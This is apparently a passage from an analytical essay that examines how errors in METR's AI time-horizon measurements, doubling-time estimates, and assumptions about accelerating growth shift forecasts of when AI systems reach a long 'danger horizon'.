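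METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of its modelling decisions. This uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models, which succeed at most of METR's tasks. Cotra reported that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 12.5 times the lower, a difference of 3.6 doublings, so the statistical uncertainty about one model's horizon is slightly larger than the tenfold error in METR's original claim. Those doublings would take 14.6 months at the faster pace and 25.5 months at the slower one.

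### Higher success rates

Someone who thinks that only reliable systems are dangerous needs a horizon at a higher success rate, which is shorter. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much shorter. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task's length, at a rate λ. It then completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt). Setting this equal to p gives a horizon of −ln(p)/λ, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon is

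ln(0.5)/ln(0.99) ≈ 69

A system with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 17 minutes. The difference is 6.1 doublings, or 24.4 months at the faster pace and 42.8 at the slower one.

The same model predicts an 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured one four to six times shorter. Success rates therefore fall more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies, and the 99% horizon is probably more than 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR has too few tasks to check this, and even in a larger suite, almost none of the tasks could be broken. METR explained in a January 2026 note that if 2% of the tasks in a suite are broken, no AI model can score above 98% and every AI model's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

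Whether the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays the same from model to model matters most for the crossing date. Up to early 2025 it did, with the 50% horizon doubling every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. A forecaster who requires 80% reliability can then use the same doubling time and add 2 to 2.6 doublings to the forecast for the 50% horizon.

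The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon may be rising in newer models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a ratio of about ten. If the increase is real, the 80% horizon has fallen almost one doubling further behind the 50% horizon, and anyone who assumes a fixed ratio is making a slope error. But much of the increase may come from the curve fitted to the model's results. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours, and the ratio fell to a little over four. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. An error of that size would move a forecast based on them by 13 or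 23 months.

### Other kinds of work

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR tested whether its trend holds outside software and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Epoch AI, a research group, gives an example of how much the levels can differ. On OSWorld, a set of simple desktop computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems then available succeeded a little over 40% of the time. Yet AI could already quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

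If domains differ in level but share the same slope, a danger horizon for any one of them can be converted to a date in the usual way. A critic of METR's chart replied in Transformer, an AI newsletter, that the benchmarks for other domains share the weaknesses of METR's: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard for all of these benchmarks. The last point is the most damaging, because if training for benchmarks speeds up progress on the work they cover, similar slopes across benchmarks are weak evidence about work that no benchmark covers.

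In some domains, a horizon means little because the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether AI can do it. METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success in understanding videos. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it, although the price should roughly reflect the hours involved. Where longer tasks aren't harder for AI, the trend in the horizon cannot predict when AI will be able to do them.

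The measured horizon on software tasks also depends on which people METR times. Its contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers, so an AI system's horizon is much shorter when measured by maintainers' times. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a blog post that estimates horizons on a separate set of machine learning tasks, uses a median AI researcher working without AI help as its standard. METR let people use AI on some of its longest tasks, which would shorten the measured times for those tasks and lower the horizons. According to the post, such differences should affect horizons more than they affect doubling times.

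Messiness has a similar effect. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

The table converts these factors to months, assuming that each is a pure level error.

| What changes the measured horizon | Factor | Doublings | Shift if D is 4 months | Shift if D is 7 months |
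|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting failed human attempts | 1.28–1.47 | 0.4–0.6 | 1.4–2.2 months | 2.5–3.9 months |
| Fitting a different curve | up to 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 months | 4.4 months |
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.8 months | 8.4 months |
| Requiring 80% success | 4–6 | 2.0–2.6 | 8.0–10.3 months | 14.0–18.1 months |
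| Timing maintainers instead of contractors | 5–18 | 2.3–4.2 | 9.3–16.7 months | 16.3–29.2 months |
| Using a computer by sight | 40–100 | 5.3–6.6 | 21.3–26.6 months | 37.3–46.5 months |
| Requiring 99% success, at a constant failure rate | 69 | 6.1 | 24.4 months | 42.8 months |

If the curve, the sample of tasks and the human times were all wrong in the same direction, the combined error would be a factor of about seven. The factors above ten come from considering a different kind of work or a higher standard of success. They depend partly on how one chooses to define the danger horizon, so better measurement of METR's current tasks would not remove them.

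### Errors that change the slope

In early 2026 METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks longer than eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the new suite was not simply easier or harder than the old one. METR reported that the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

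When METR switched to its new task suite, its estimate of the horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and rose from 138 minutes to 214 for GPT-5. The growth in the horizon between these two models, which were released 21 months apart, was therefore 16-fold (4.0 doublings) on the old suite and 59-fold (5.9 doublings) on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and so a slightly different trend. The suites share many tasks, so an entirely new suite could change the doubling time more.

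In the example, the change of task suite shortens the predicted wait for a 2,000-hour horizon from 36.0 months to 28.6. METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is a weaker check than it seems because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and used their old horizons in the new trend.

Errors in the human times can also change the slope of the trend if they depend on task length. Kwa and colleagues saw this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, where horizons appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. SWE-bench's annotators had estimated times for engineers who already knew the code, which understated how long the tasks would take METR's contractors, especially the easiest ones. Weaker models succeed mostly on easy tasks, so their horizons came out too low and growth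 looked too fast.

Overestimating the length of long tasks relative to short ones has little effect on a doubling time measured over a long period, but a much larger effect on one measured over a short period. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks are overestimated by a factor of two relative to the shortest, a trend across the whole range has really covered 12.3 doublings, and the doubling time is wrong by about 8%. METR's horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after March 2025. If a twofold overestimate affected the growth measured in those months, the true growth would be threefold, and the doubling time would be 5.7 months instead of 3.5.

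METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated how long the rest would take them. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours in METR's original suite, and the best models advanced in that range in 2025.

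Some errors that look like level errors mainly affect the newest models. When task lengths are noisy, the tasks recorded as longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, and only the strongest models' horizons depend much on those tasks. METR's rough correction for this noise lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% but barely changed those of models before Claude Opus 4.5. The correction would lengthen the doubling time measured from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 by about 9%. Leaving out the tasks METR has published cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks.

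ErnestScribbler could not test for a bias that works in the opposite direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, their fast times would make those tasks look too short. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

### When equal factors are not equal steps

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, which raises a different problem with the slope. A slight improvement in a system can move its horizon across most of that range. This makes the horizons of GPT-4-era systems hard to estimate precisely, and some of their estimates for these systems lie outside METR's 95% intervals. This may be one reason why GPT-4's horizon moved so much when the suite changed.

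Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each system's ability from the tasks it solves, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The straight line on METR's chart may therefore describe steady growth in ability, which human time tracks well across the whole suite but poorly among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

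*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method and reaches a result more favourable to METR. It infers each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and finds that difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation, and horizons doubled about every six months. The two results are compatible because the flat stretch covers about four of the nearly 17 doublings in human time between one second and 30 hours. *BRIDGE* also takes its human times from METR, so its agreement with METR does not show that those times are right.

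For a danger horizon of 2,000 hours, the relation between task length and difficulty for AI matters most at lengths where nobody has measured it. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so nearly all of the climb from 20 to 2,000 hours lies beyond them. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why difficulty should keep rising by the same amount with each doubling of task length. If ability grows steadily but tasks between 100 and 1,000 hours are all about equally hard for AI, the trend passes through that range almost at once and reaches 2,000 hours after 13.3 months at the faster pace, instead of 26.6. If each doubling in that range is twice as hard as usual, the wait is 39.9 months.

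This also casts doubt on the idea that a tenfold error in the danger horizon always shifts the predicted date by the same amount. Guessing 100 hours when the truth is 1,000 would barely change the predicted date in the first case but make it 26.6 months too early in the second. The three-doublings rule holds only if each tenfold increase in task length takes the same time, and the data between 2 and 30 minutes already contain an exception.

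### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark horizons are far longer than those AI achieves in real research. He relies on a November 2026 OpenAI report on research acceleration and the "jagged frontier" (AI's uneven abilities compared with people's), and on Google's published description of its model Gemini 4 Argon. Both documents contain data on how AI performs on the companies' own work.

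To compare benchmark horizons with internal ones, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to METR horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's when he matches the models. For the best models available on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal 80% horizons are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

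A constant gap of 33 to 41 times is a level error of 5.0 to 5.4 doublings. It delays the crossing date by 20 to 21 months at the faster pace and by 35 to 37.5 months at the slower one. In the example, the central forecast at the faster pace moves from 26.6 months to about 47. This is a long delay, but much shorter than the decades a reader of Naam's charts might expect from a gap of that size.

Whether to add the delay depends on how someone chose the danger horizon. For example, the horizon Lifland required for a superhuman coder was 20 times longer on tasks like METR's than on real work. Anyone who sets a long danger horizon because METR's tasks are too tidy has already allowed for most of Naam's gap, and would count it twice by also lowering the current horizon.

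Naam responds to the objections that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some tasks may be impossible. The first objection is fair because an error in converting index scores to horizons would change all his ratios. Anthropic's lead could help explain the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which compare each company with the best models anywhere, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, for which he matched the models.

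Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the horizon at 80% success. Suppose an AI system fails some share of real tasks whatever their length, perhaps because it lacks access to something it needs. If the share is 15%, the system must succeed on 94% of the other tasks to reach 80% overall. On a logistic curve whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, this makes the overall 80% horizon four times shorter. A share of 19.4% makes it 33 times shorter, and at 20% the horizon falls to zero. Even at 19.4%, the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of only 1.6, which would delay a crossing date defined at 50% success by about three months at the faster pace. Both companies are unlikely to have a share so close to 20%, so impossible tasks probably explain only part of the gap. Still, they can make a gap measured at 80% success much larger than the gap at 50%.

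Naam's claim that the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons is widening is more serious for the argument, because a widening gap is an error in the slope of the trend. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as real-work horizons today and that ratio doubles every year, a horizon that doubles every four months on benchmarks doubles every six months on real work. The real-work horizon then reaches 2,000 hours in 70 months, compared with 47 if the gap stays constant.

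Four months is a short time to measure a slope, since benchmark horizons double only about once in that period. The internal horizon may also be very sensitive to what people ask AI to do. In the calculation with impossible tasks, raising their share from 19.0% to 19.4% shortens the 80% horizon by 40%, enough to hide most of a doubling. OpenAI's staff may well give harder work to better models, which could have a similar effect even if the models' progress hasn't slowed.

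METR did not find a slower trend on messier tasks than on tidier ones, but a program could score all of those tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later extended METR's tests to more open-ended work. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reported. A task that every model fails gives no horizon or doubling time, so METR will need some successes on such work before it can tell whether the gap is constant or growing.

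## When the doubling time is itself uncertain

METR does not know whether AI improves as fast on real work as on its benchmark, and its estimate of the benchmark trend is uncertain too. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further away the danger horizon is. The waiting time is D × log₂(H/h), so if the true doubling time is ΔD months longer than the estimate, the wait grows by

ΔT = ΔD × log₂(H/h)

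If the doubling time is ΔD months longer than expected, AI reaches the danger horizon ΔD months later for every doubling it still needs. For example, if the doubling time is seven months instead of four, AI reaches 40 hours, which is one doubling away, three months later than predicted. The delay is 10.0 months for 200 hours, 19.9 months for 2,000 hours and 29.9 months for 20,000 hours. A tenfold error in the danger horizon shifts the date by 13.3 months if the doubling time is four months and by 23.3 months if it is seven, however far away the danger horizon is. For the best guess of 2,000 hours, changing the doubling time from four to seven months therefore shifts the date more than a tenfold error does at a four-month doubling time, and slightly less than one does at a seven-month doubling time.

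In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month. At 218 days per doubling, reaching a month would take 4.8 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the wait would grow by 4.8 years, but if every horizon were half as long, it would grow by only 0.6 years. Comparing twofold errors understates the importance of the danger horizon, because a guess about it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would add two years in this example, while nobody expects the doubling time to be wrong by that much.

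An error in the doubling time can also be expressed as an error in the danger horizon. Multiplying D by k has the same effect on the wait as raising the ratio H/h to the power k, because

k × log₂(H/h) = log₂((H/h)^k)

Increasing the doubling time from four months to seven makes k equal to 1.75, and 100 to the power 1.75 is about 3,160. This delays the crossing date as much as raising the danger horizon from 2,000 hours to 63,000 would at the four-month pace, which is a 32-fold error. For a danger horizon of 20,000 hours, the same change in the doubling time has the same effect as a 178-fold error.

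### The break-even distance

Let n be the distance in doublings. The change from four to seven months costs 3n months, and a tenfold error in the danger horizon costs 3.32 × D months. The two are equal when

n = 3.32 × D / 3

If D is four months, n is 4.4 doublings, so the danger horizon is about 22 times the current horizon. If D is seven months, n is 7.8 doublings and the ratio is about 215. With a current horizon of 20 hours, the doubling time matters more for danger horizons above roughly 430 hours if D is four months, and above roughly 4,300 hours if D is seven months. The best guess of 2,000 hours lies between the two.

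An error of ΔD in the doubling time D shifts the predicted date as much as an error of a factor of f in the danger horizon when the danger horizon is log₂(f) × D/ΔD doublings away. With D at four months, a one-month increase in the doubling time matters more than a tenfold error in the danger horizon only if the danger horizon is over 10,000 times the current horizon. If the doubling time could instead be seven months and the danger horizon is uncertain by only a factor of three, the doubling time matters more once the danger horizon is over 4.3 times the current horizon.

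### Estimates since March 2025

METR's researchers first fitted a trend to nine models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons doubled about every six months. Only two of the models were from 2023, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. The researchers therefore wrote 66 tasks that take people less than a minute, so they could also measure much older models. The longer trend, which METR published in March 2025, had a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

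A longer period gives a more precise slope because it includes more models, spread over more time. If models come out at a steady rate and scatter around the line by a constant amount, halving the period makes the standard error of the slope 2.8 times as large. But the older models improve the forecast only if the doubling time has stayed the same.

Estimates of the doubling time for 2024 show how unstable a short fit can be. Using all its tasks, METR first calculated 104 days from the 2024 models, then revised this to 143 days in the current version of the paper. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024, 135 for 2025 and 210 historically. With METR's early figure of three months included, the estimates for 2024 differ by a factor of two and imply waits of between 20 and 40 months in the example.

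In January 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days for the period since 2024, without an interval. The old task suite gave 109 days for the period since 2024, so part of the apparent speed-up came from the change of suite. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9.

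| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Interval | Wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Since 2019 | 212 days | 171–249 days | 46.3 months (37.3–54.3) |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 only | 135 days | Not given | 29.5 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | Not given | 42.8 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 28.6 months (23.4–35.1) |
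| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | Not given | 19.4 months |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Since June 2023 | 4.8 months | 3.8–5.8 months | 31.9 months (25.2–38.5) |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Recent trend | 3.6 months | 2.1–4.9 months | 23.9 months (14.0–32.6) |

Fitting METR's January 2026 trend to models from 2024 onward, instead of from 2019 onward, shortens the predicted wait by 23.4 months. At 131 days per doubling, this choice of models alone shifts the date as much as a more than fortyfold error in the danger horizon would.

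The interval from March 2025 doesn't overlap with METR's interval since 2023 or with the one from November 2026. All three could still be correct, because each describes how precisely METR knows the average pace over one period, not how much the pace might change afterwards. The methods also differ slightly. Until 3 March 2026, METR mistakenly included a penalty term when fitting its success curves, so the January and November estimates are not strictly comparable.

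The short doubling times since 2023 could be partly due to where GPT-4 started. METR now puts the first GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes, near the start of the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. A trend that includes models crossing that stretch might overstate the pace at longer horizons. But the horizons METR has measured above 30 minutes don't show a slowdown. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 3.7 months.

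*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine learning tasks, supports a doubling time of between four and five months. It gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times METR's figure. If both trends continue from that model, the WeirdML trend reaches 2,000 hours around May 2028 and METR's trend since 2023 reaches it around October 2028. The threefold disagreement about the current horizon changes the predicted date by only a few months because the two doubling times are similar.

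### Dates from the November 2026 estimate

The upper end of the interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months is 2.3 times its lower end, compared with 1.5 times for the March 2025 interval. The table converts the newer interval to dates for the example, starting from a horizon of 20 hours in early December 2026.

| Danger horizon | If D is 2.1 months | If D is 3.6 months | If D is 4.9 months | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
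| 200 hours | July 2027 | December 2027 | April 2028 | 9 months |
| 2,000 hours | February 2028 | December 2028 | August 2029 | 19 months |
| 20,000 hours | September 2028 | December 2029 | December 2030 | 28 months |

The spread between the dates predicted at the fastest and slowest pace triples from the top row to the bottom one, because 20,000 hours is three times as many doublings away as 200 hours. For 2,000 hours, the spread is larger than the 12-month shift caused by a tenfold error in the danger horizon at the central pace.

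Kinniment and colleagues' own extrapolation puts a 200-hour horizon in July 2027, five months earlier than the central date in the table. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the trend would have to be at 40 to 50 hours in November 2026 to reach 200 by then, a little more than one doubling above the example's 20. At the same pace, it would reach 2,000 hours in July 2028 and 20,000 in July 2029. All of these dates rely on extending the trend well past the lengths that METR can measure reliably.

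### Combining the two uncertainties

Most forecasters are unsure of both the doubling time and the danger horizon. The waiting time T is the product of the doubling time D and the distance n. If the errors in D and n are independent, then

(relative error of T)² ≈ (relative error of D)² + (relative error of n)²

where a relative error is a standard deviation divided by the mean.

A forecaster who accepts METR's recent trend but also gives weight to Naam's evidence of slower growth on real work could reasonably think that doubling times of four and seven months are equally likely. The mean doubling time is then 5.5 months and the standard deviation is 1.5 months, so the relative error of D is 27%. The mean distance is 6.64 doublings. If the standard deviation of the danger horizon is one factor of ten, or 3.32 doublings, the relative error of n is 50%. The squares of the two relative errors,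 0.074 and 0.25, add up to 0.324, which has a square root of 0.57. The mean wait is 36.5 months, and its standard deviation is about 57% of this, or 20.8 months. The exact standard deviation is slightly higher, at 21.4 months, because the approximation leaves out the product of the two squared relative errors.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the danger horizon. If the forecaster learned that the doubling time was exactly 5.5 months, the standard deviation would fall only to 18.3 months. Learning instead that the danger horizon was exactly 2,000 hours would reduce it to 10.0 months.

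The break-even distance suggested instead that the two errors matter about equally at 2,000 hours, because it compared a change in D from four to seven months, which is two standard deviations of this forecaster's belief about D, with a tenfold error in the danger horizon, which is only one standard deviation of the belief about that horizon. With one standard deviation of each, the break-even distance is 12.2 doublings, a ratio of about 4,600. But if research narrowed the danger horizon to within a factor of three, the relative error of n would fall to 24%, and the doubling time would become the larger source of uncertainty.

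The formula's assumption of independence is reasonable for errors in the danger horizon, which have nothing to do with METR's trend line. It is less reasonable for errors in the current horizon if the forecaster reads both that horizon and the doubling time off the trend line. The position of a fitted line is least uncertain near the middle of its data, so a line that is too steep is also too high at its recent end. Both errors make the forecast too early.

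For example, suppose the midpoint of the data is 20 months ago and the line has a doubling time of four months. If the line is at 20 hours today, it was at 37.5 minutes at the midpoint. Now suppose the doubling time is actually five months and the line still passes through 37.5 minutes at the midpoint. The line is then at only 10 hours today, and the wait for 2,000 hours is 38.2 months instead of 26.6. If the current horizon had stayed at 20 hours, the wait would have been 33.2 months. With the correlation, the same one-month error in the doubling time therefore adds 11.6 months to the wait instead of 6.6.

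Starting from a separate measurement of the latest model avoids much of this problem. But METR's measurement of a single strong model can easily be off by a factor of two, and the latest model may be above or below the trend.

### How well past forecasts anticipated the pace

In its first paper, METR tested how errors in its data would affect the date at which AI reaches a horizon of one working month. For each source of error, it altered the data at random 10,000 times and recalculated the date each time. It varied the samples of tasks, attempts and models, multiplied the times humans took by random factors, and tried different settings for the fit. With these errors combined, the central date was late 2029 and the 80% interval was about two years wide. The interval was this narrow because a doubling time much longer than eight months seemed unlikely.

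The analysis left out future changes in the trend and differences between METR's tasks and real work, which METR said accounted for most of its uncertainty. When announcing the results, METR also reported that fitting only the data from 2024 and 2025 brought the date forward by about 2.5 years, more than the full width of the 80% interval. At seven months per doubling, 2.5 years is 4.3 doublings, equivalent to an error of about twentyfold in the danger horizon.

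The formula gives a similar shift. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes, was 7.4 doublings short of a working month. If each of those doublings takes 104 days instead of 212, the wait is 2.2 years shorter.

METR had less confidence in the faster trend because it included only six models, but later measurements have favoured it. Over the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, the horizon would have grown from about one hour to a little over three with a doubling time of 212 days, or to about 11 with a doubling time of 104 days. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 12 hours. Two models are weak evidence about a growth rate, but even the lower end of that estimate's interval, 5.3 hours, is above what the slower trend predicted.

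The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in the same direction. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about 12 doublings short of the three years that Kokotajlo had first thought an Automated Coder would need. Under steady growth, the shorter doubling time would bring his date forward by about 18 months. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one, which would have roughly a third of that effect. His actual median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of both changes and new data, and his model also allows growth to speed up.

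Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the horizon at the end of the year had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40, and it soon looked too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released 13 months before the end of 2026, had a horizon of about five hours. Growing from there to 15 hours by the end of the year requires a doubling time of 8.2 months, while 24 hours requires 5.8 months and 40 hours requires 4.3. Two weeks after the forecast, METR published an estimate that the doubling time since 2023 had been 131 days, which is also 4.3 months, so the horizon would reach Cotra's 80th percentile if growth only continued at that pace.

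Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long. METR's interval for the older model was 170 to 729 minutes, which overlaps with the interval for the newer one, so the size of the jump is uncertain. Cotra also considered 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months of the year left, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Her new guess for the year-end horizon was more than 100 hours.

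Reaching 100 hours by the end of 2026 would require a doubling time of 3.0 months, about half of what the January median implied. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5, AI would reach a danger horizon of 2,000 hours in January 2028 at the faster pace and in January 2030 at the slower one. Cotra did not propose either date, because she forecast only to the end of 2026.

METR's November extrapolation suggests that her second guess may have been too high. If the trend reaches 200 hours in July 2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, it passed 24 hours around August 2026 and will pass 100 hours around March 2027. By that measure, her January forecast was about four months too late and her March forecast about three months too early. The two guesses differed by a factor of four, but that is only two doublings, so both were within a few months of the trend.

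Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. ryan_greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that there had been fairly strong arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, the newest model at the time, was almost two doublings short. METR's estimates passed eight hours about six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

New models will improve the estimate of the doubling time, but not very quickly. Starting from 20 hours, the best systems will reach 160 hours in a year if the doubling time is four months and 66 hours if it is seven. These differ by a factor of only 2.4, and METR's intervals for single models are so wide that one new model a year from now might fit either pace. Several models would distinguish the two paces better, provided METR has enough tasks of that length, but the pace could change again during the year.

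## When growth speeds up, slows or stops

The pace of doubling could also change in a regular way, with each doubling taking a little less or a little more time than the one before. A tenfold error then costs a different number of months depending on how long the danger horizon is. Let r be the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, so that r is 0.9 if doublings get 10% shorter and 1.1 if they get 10% longer. If the next doubling takes D months, the one after it takes rD, then r²D and so on. Adding these up gives the wait for a danger horizon that is n doublings away:

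T = D × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

When r is 1, the sum is D × n, the formula for steady growth. The table applies both formulas to the example, where the current horizon is 20 hours and the next doubling takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | 200 hours | 2,000 hours | 20,000 hours | Any horizon, however long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time | 10.5 months | 15.5 months | 17.8 months | 20 months |
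| 10% less time | 11.8 months | 20.1 months | 26.0 months | 40 months |
| 5% less time | 12.5 months | 23.1 months | 32.0 months | 80 months |
| The same time | 13.3 months | 26.6 months | 39.9 months | No limit |
| 10% more time | 14.9 months | 35.3 months | 63.4 months | No limit |

The choice of curve moves the predicted date by less than five months if the danger horizon is 200 hours, and by almost four years if it is 20,000 hours.

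### If each doubling takes less time

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the last. If each takes 10% less, the first tenfold increase in the horizon takes 2.95 times as long as the first doubling, the second 2.08 times and the third 1.47 times. Infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first doubling, so the trend passes every horizon within 40 months if the first doubling takes four months, and within 70 if it takes seven.

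An error in the danger horizon shifts the predicted date much less on this curve than under steady growth. If the true value is 20,000 hours instead of 2,000, AI reaches it 5.9 months later, rather than 13.3 months later. Even a danger horizon of a million hours, or five centuries of work, would add only about a year.

The predicted date depends much more on the rate at which the doublings shorten than on the danger horizon. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the wait to reach a very long danger horizon doubles from 40 months to 80. Nobody has a good estimate of this rate, and small differences in it are hard to see in a few years of data.

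Lifland and Jurkovic gave weight to superexponential growth in the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, and the blogger titotal attacked that part of the forecast in a long critique in 2025. Under such growth, the starting horizon has little effect on the predicted date. Lifland's central requirement for a superhuman coder was an 80% horizon of 20,000 hours, and the best 80% horizon in April 2025 was about 15 minutes. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter, reaching 20,000 hours takes 32.8 months from 15 minutes, 36.1 months from 15 seconds, and 39.5 months from 15 microseconds. If every doubling took four months, starting from 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes would add almost two years.

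The forecaster's choice of curve can make the predicted date nearly the same for any starting horizon. The curve may still be right, but the date then depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the rate at which doubling times shorten, so measuring today's horizon more accurately would do little to test the forecast.

METR's claim about tenfold errors also depends on a curve, but that curve fitted METR's early data better than a hyperbola did. A hyperbola, like the 10% curve, reaches infinity on a fixed date.

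### Kokotajlo's argument for an infinite horizon

Kokotajlo argued for superexponential growth in a reply to METR's announcement of its results in March 2025. He suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time on average, and reported that a quick calculation with Lifland had put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028 on that assumption. He imagined an AI system that can do ten-year tasks with near-perfect reliability. He thought it would be strange if that system could not also do 160-year tasks, and if the four doublings in between took another two years. He also argued that AI would at some point match human professionals at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite, and that steady doubling could never produce an infinite horizon.

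He also argued that later doublings should be easier because they may require fewer new skills. A system that can do tasks only up to some length must lack a skill that longer tasks need. Going from one hour to ten hours may require many new skills, while going from one year to ten years may require few.

Anthony DiGiovanni replied that Kokotajlo had asserted the first point without arguing for it. While answering, Kokotajlo realized that the point depended on how the horizon is defined. If the horizon is the length of the longest task at which AI does as well as humans, it becomes infinite once AI does as well as humans at everything. METR's horizon is the length of task that AI can complete, whether or not humans would do better. Kokotajlo accepted that such a horizon could grow smoothly for a billion years without becoming infinite.

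Another commenter pointed out that METR measures a task's length only from successful human attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but almost all other mathematicians would have failed however long they tried, so it was not a seven-year task for mathematicians in general. At such lengths, the time a human takes is a poor measure of difficulty. Kokotajlo concluded that either the trend must eventually become faster than exponential or some unknown finite horizon already matches the best humans. He became less confident in the argument from definitions and more interested in the argument about skills.

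Commenters also objected to the skills argument. One suggested that skills improve gradually and can keep improving past the human level, so there may be no moment when AI acquires the last missing one. Kokotajlo agreed that skills are a matter of degree but thought this only complicated his argument. Another commenter suggested that higher-level skills might take longer to learn because useful training data for them are much scarcer. This would make later doublings harder, the opposite of what Kokotajlo expected.

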